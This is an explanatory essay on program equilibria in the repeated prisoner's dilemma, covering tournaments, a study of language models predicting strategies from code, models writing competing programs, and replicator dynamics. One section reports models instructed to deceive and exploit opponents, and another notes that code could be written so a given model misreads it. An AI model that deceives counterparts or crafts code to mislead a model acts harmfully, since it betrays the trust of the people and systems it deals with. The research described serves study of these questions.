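SimHatingTitForTat, which did not simulate, had the second-highest average score in the first stage, behind CheeseBot. It played tit for tat but defected permanently against any opponent that departed from tit for tat. DavidMonRoBot's author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well as DavidMonRoBot, which could look for exploitable behaviour only in the three entries that did not simulate. In a game of 100 rounds, the record of play provides most of the information that matters. A program that defects only in the last round against tit for tat scores 302 instead of 300, so simulation can prevent only a small loss.

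The elimination format also gave programs a reason to lower each other's scores. TatForTit defected against CheeseBot in round 98, after which both defected to the end. TatForTit scored 298 and CheeseBot 293, although each would have scored 300 by cooperating. Losing 2 points to make a rival lose 7 is a mistake in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it can decide a tournament in which only the ranking counts. So neither tournament tests whether programs are in equilibrium in the game they nominally play.

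### Can language models predict a program from its code?

Reading code takes skill, and most of the 2013 entrants did not try to write a program that could do it. Language models, trained on large amounts of text and code, offer another way to predict what a program will do without running it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested twelve models on 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from Axelrod, a public library of Python programs.

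Each model read one program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compared the prediction with an actual run. They removed the comments from the code so that the model could not rely on a description of the strategy. In a second version they also replaced the names of the strategies, and in a third they scrambled every name in the code.

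| Model | Original names | Strategy names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

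Always giving the more common of the two possible answers would be right at least half the time, and Mistral Small did worse than that when it answered directly. With 239 programs, the best scores have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, which is too large to rank the leading models. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

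The models made more mistakes on programs that use random numbers. Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable. A program that has a 5% chance of defecting in each round will cooperate in all ten rounds in about 60% of runs, so even a model that understood the code perfectly could not be sure of the result.

An accuracy of 88% would be enough to support cooperation under the standard payoffs, if it applied to every opponent. Suppose Row reads Column's program, correctly predicts its action with probability a, and copies the prediction. Column earns 2a on average by cooperating and 1 + 2(1 − a) by defecting. Cooperation is at least as good if

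2a ≥ 3 − 2a, which gives a ≥ ¾.

At 88% accuracy, Column earns 1.76 by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. However, if both players predicted this way and made independent mistakes, they would both cooperate only about 77% of the time. The calculation also assumes that Column has not written the program to mislead Row. The programs in the Axelrod library are ordinary strategies, but a player in a program game could search for code that a particular model misreads.

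The test does not involve infinite regress, because the opponent is always a constant cooperator and every program finishes. If a program uses no random numbers, running it for ten rounds would always give the right answer. Predicting a program's behavior by reading its code would be more useful when the program runs its reader in return, but the test does not measure that. It measures only how a program treats a constant cooperator, and Quinn's program made that information misleading.

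### Language models that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play program games. In each of ten meta-rounds, two copies of Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program. The programs received each other's source code and then played a base game for ten rounds. From the second meta-round on, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and the results so far before writing its program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated every pairing ten times.

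The two base games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the 2014 tournament, and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that colour. Cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone.

The models received one of three instructions. Some had to maximise their payoff, the cooperative type had to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and the deceptive type could use deception where it helped. All three types earned most against the cooperative type. The other two exploited it moderately, but the deceptive type did not earn much more than its opponents.

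Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how the text of an opponent's code passed through each program and whether it affected later steps. The programs relied on this text most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became shorter and simpler, and most ended up as variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they generally became more complex, since a program has to keep track of positions and coins.

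The models still wrote their later programs in response to the opponent's. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each program written after the first meta-round with the opponent's previous one and classified only 9.9% as unrelated. The model writing the program, rather than the program itself, now adapted to the opponent. Once a model has read the opponent's last program, it can write a suitable reply without including code that reads the next one.

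Reading code is still useful. In the first meta-round there is no earlier program to study, so reading the opponent's code during the game is the only way to learn about it in advance. In later meta-rounds the model has two other sources of information, but neither would be available in a single game with no history, as in most of the theorems.

The results also don't show how often programs ran their opponents' code, because the measure counts any use of the opponent's text, including a search for a particular word. In one Coin Game, a model wrote a program that considered each of its own possible moves, simulated a reply, and chose the move with the best score. The simulated reply came from a simple rule that always takes the nearest gain, not from the opponent's program. Because that rule doesn't simulate anyone, the program halts whatever the opponent does, but its predictions are accurate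 only to the extent that the opponent follows the rule.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that they studied only two games, each with two players, and that the models' training data probably included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model that writes tit for tat may therefore be reproducing a famous strategy instead of working one out from the situation. The Coin Game is a better test of whether a model can work out a strategy, because it has no such well-known solution.

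### Populations in which successful programs spread

A tournament result depends on who happens to enter. A common way to reduce this dependence is to let successful programs become more frequent, so that later generations mostly face programs that have done well. Replicator dynamics describe this process. If xᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ its average payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

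rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Types that earn more than average grow, and types that earn less shrink.

In a population of proof-based FairBots and DefectBots under the standard payoffs, a FairBot earns 2 from another FairBot and 1 from a DefectBot, while a DefectBot always earns 1. If x is the share of FairBots, a FairBot earns 1 + x on average. The share of FairBots therefore grows at the rate x²(1 − x), which is positive whenever both types are present, so the population approaches full cooperation. Growth is slow while FairBots are rare because they seldom meet each other.

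In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots earn 2 like everyone else, so their share can drift upwards. If they make up a share y and a few DefectBots arrive, a DefectBot earns 3y + (1 − y) = 1 + 2y. This is more than 2 if y is above one half, so defection can then spread again. PrudentBots would keep CooperateBots rare by defecting against them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to their three types of model. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising type took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares. They suggest that the cooperative type did better in this game because tit for tat is easy to write as a program.

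They describe these stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but the evidence for this is weak. The types are instructions to a model, and each payoff is an average over the many different programs the model wrote. A population can therefore be stable against the other two instructions even if a player could gain by submitting some other program.

Duclaux and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to programs whose outcomes they had mostly established by proof. They found that the dynamics can lead to cooperative equilibria that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma lacks, both when programs see each other's full code and when they see less.

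### How much must a program know about its opponent?

Duclaux and colleagues model partial information by giving each program a belief about its opponent, expressed as probabilities, instead of the opponent's source code. They take the position of a game designer who decides what each program can observe. For example, a program might learn how its opponent answers certain questions.

Whether mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on whether a player can defect without changing the opponent's information. Suppose a company offers two programs, one that cooperates and one that defects, and an opponent sees only the company's name. The opponent forms the same belief in both cases and must act the same way. If it cooperates, a player can switch to the program that defects and earn 3 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

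The same reasoning applies to other games. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and play actions a₁ and a₂. Suppose also that player 1 could switch to a program that plays any other action b while the opponent's belief stays the same. The opponent would still play a₂, so player 1 would get u₁(b, a₂). Since player 1 cannot gain by switching,

u₁(a₁, a₂) ≥ u₁(b, a₂) for every action b.

If player 2 can also switch without being noticed, the corresponding condition holds for player 2. Together the two conditions define a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The players can then reach only outcomes they could have reached without partial information, and in the prisoner's dilemma both defect.

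However, programs can cooperate without seeing each other's full source code. If the company had to label its two programs correctly, an opponent could cooperate with one and defect against the other without reading either. CliqueBot receives its opponent's full source code but only checks whether that code matches its own. A label that correctly reports the relevant behaviour can support cooperation even between programs with different source code, which CliqueBot would defect against.

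Labels can also be unreliable. Suppose an opponent notices a defection with probability d and then defects too, but otherwise cooperates. A defector earns 3 − 2d on average, which is no more than mutual cooperation earns if d is at least one half. Cooperation collapses if d is lower. Once d reaches one half, more accurate labels have no further benefit, as long as they never mistake a cooperator for a defector.

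Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments that more information leads to more cooperation. They concentrate on proof-based programs to exclude infinite regress, and their model admits only programs that halt for every opponent and every belief. The experiments therefore cannot show how programs should avoid the regress.

The model also allows only a finite list of programs, and an equilibrium on such a list can disappear when the list grows. If the list contains CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot-1, two copies of FairBot-1 are in equilibrium, because a player who switches to DefectBot gets 1 instead of 2, and one who switches to CooperateBot still gets 2. Adding a program that defects against FairBot-1's exact text and cooperates with everything else breaks this equilibrium, because a player who switches to it gets 3.
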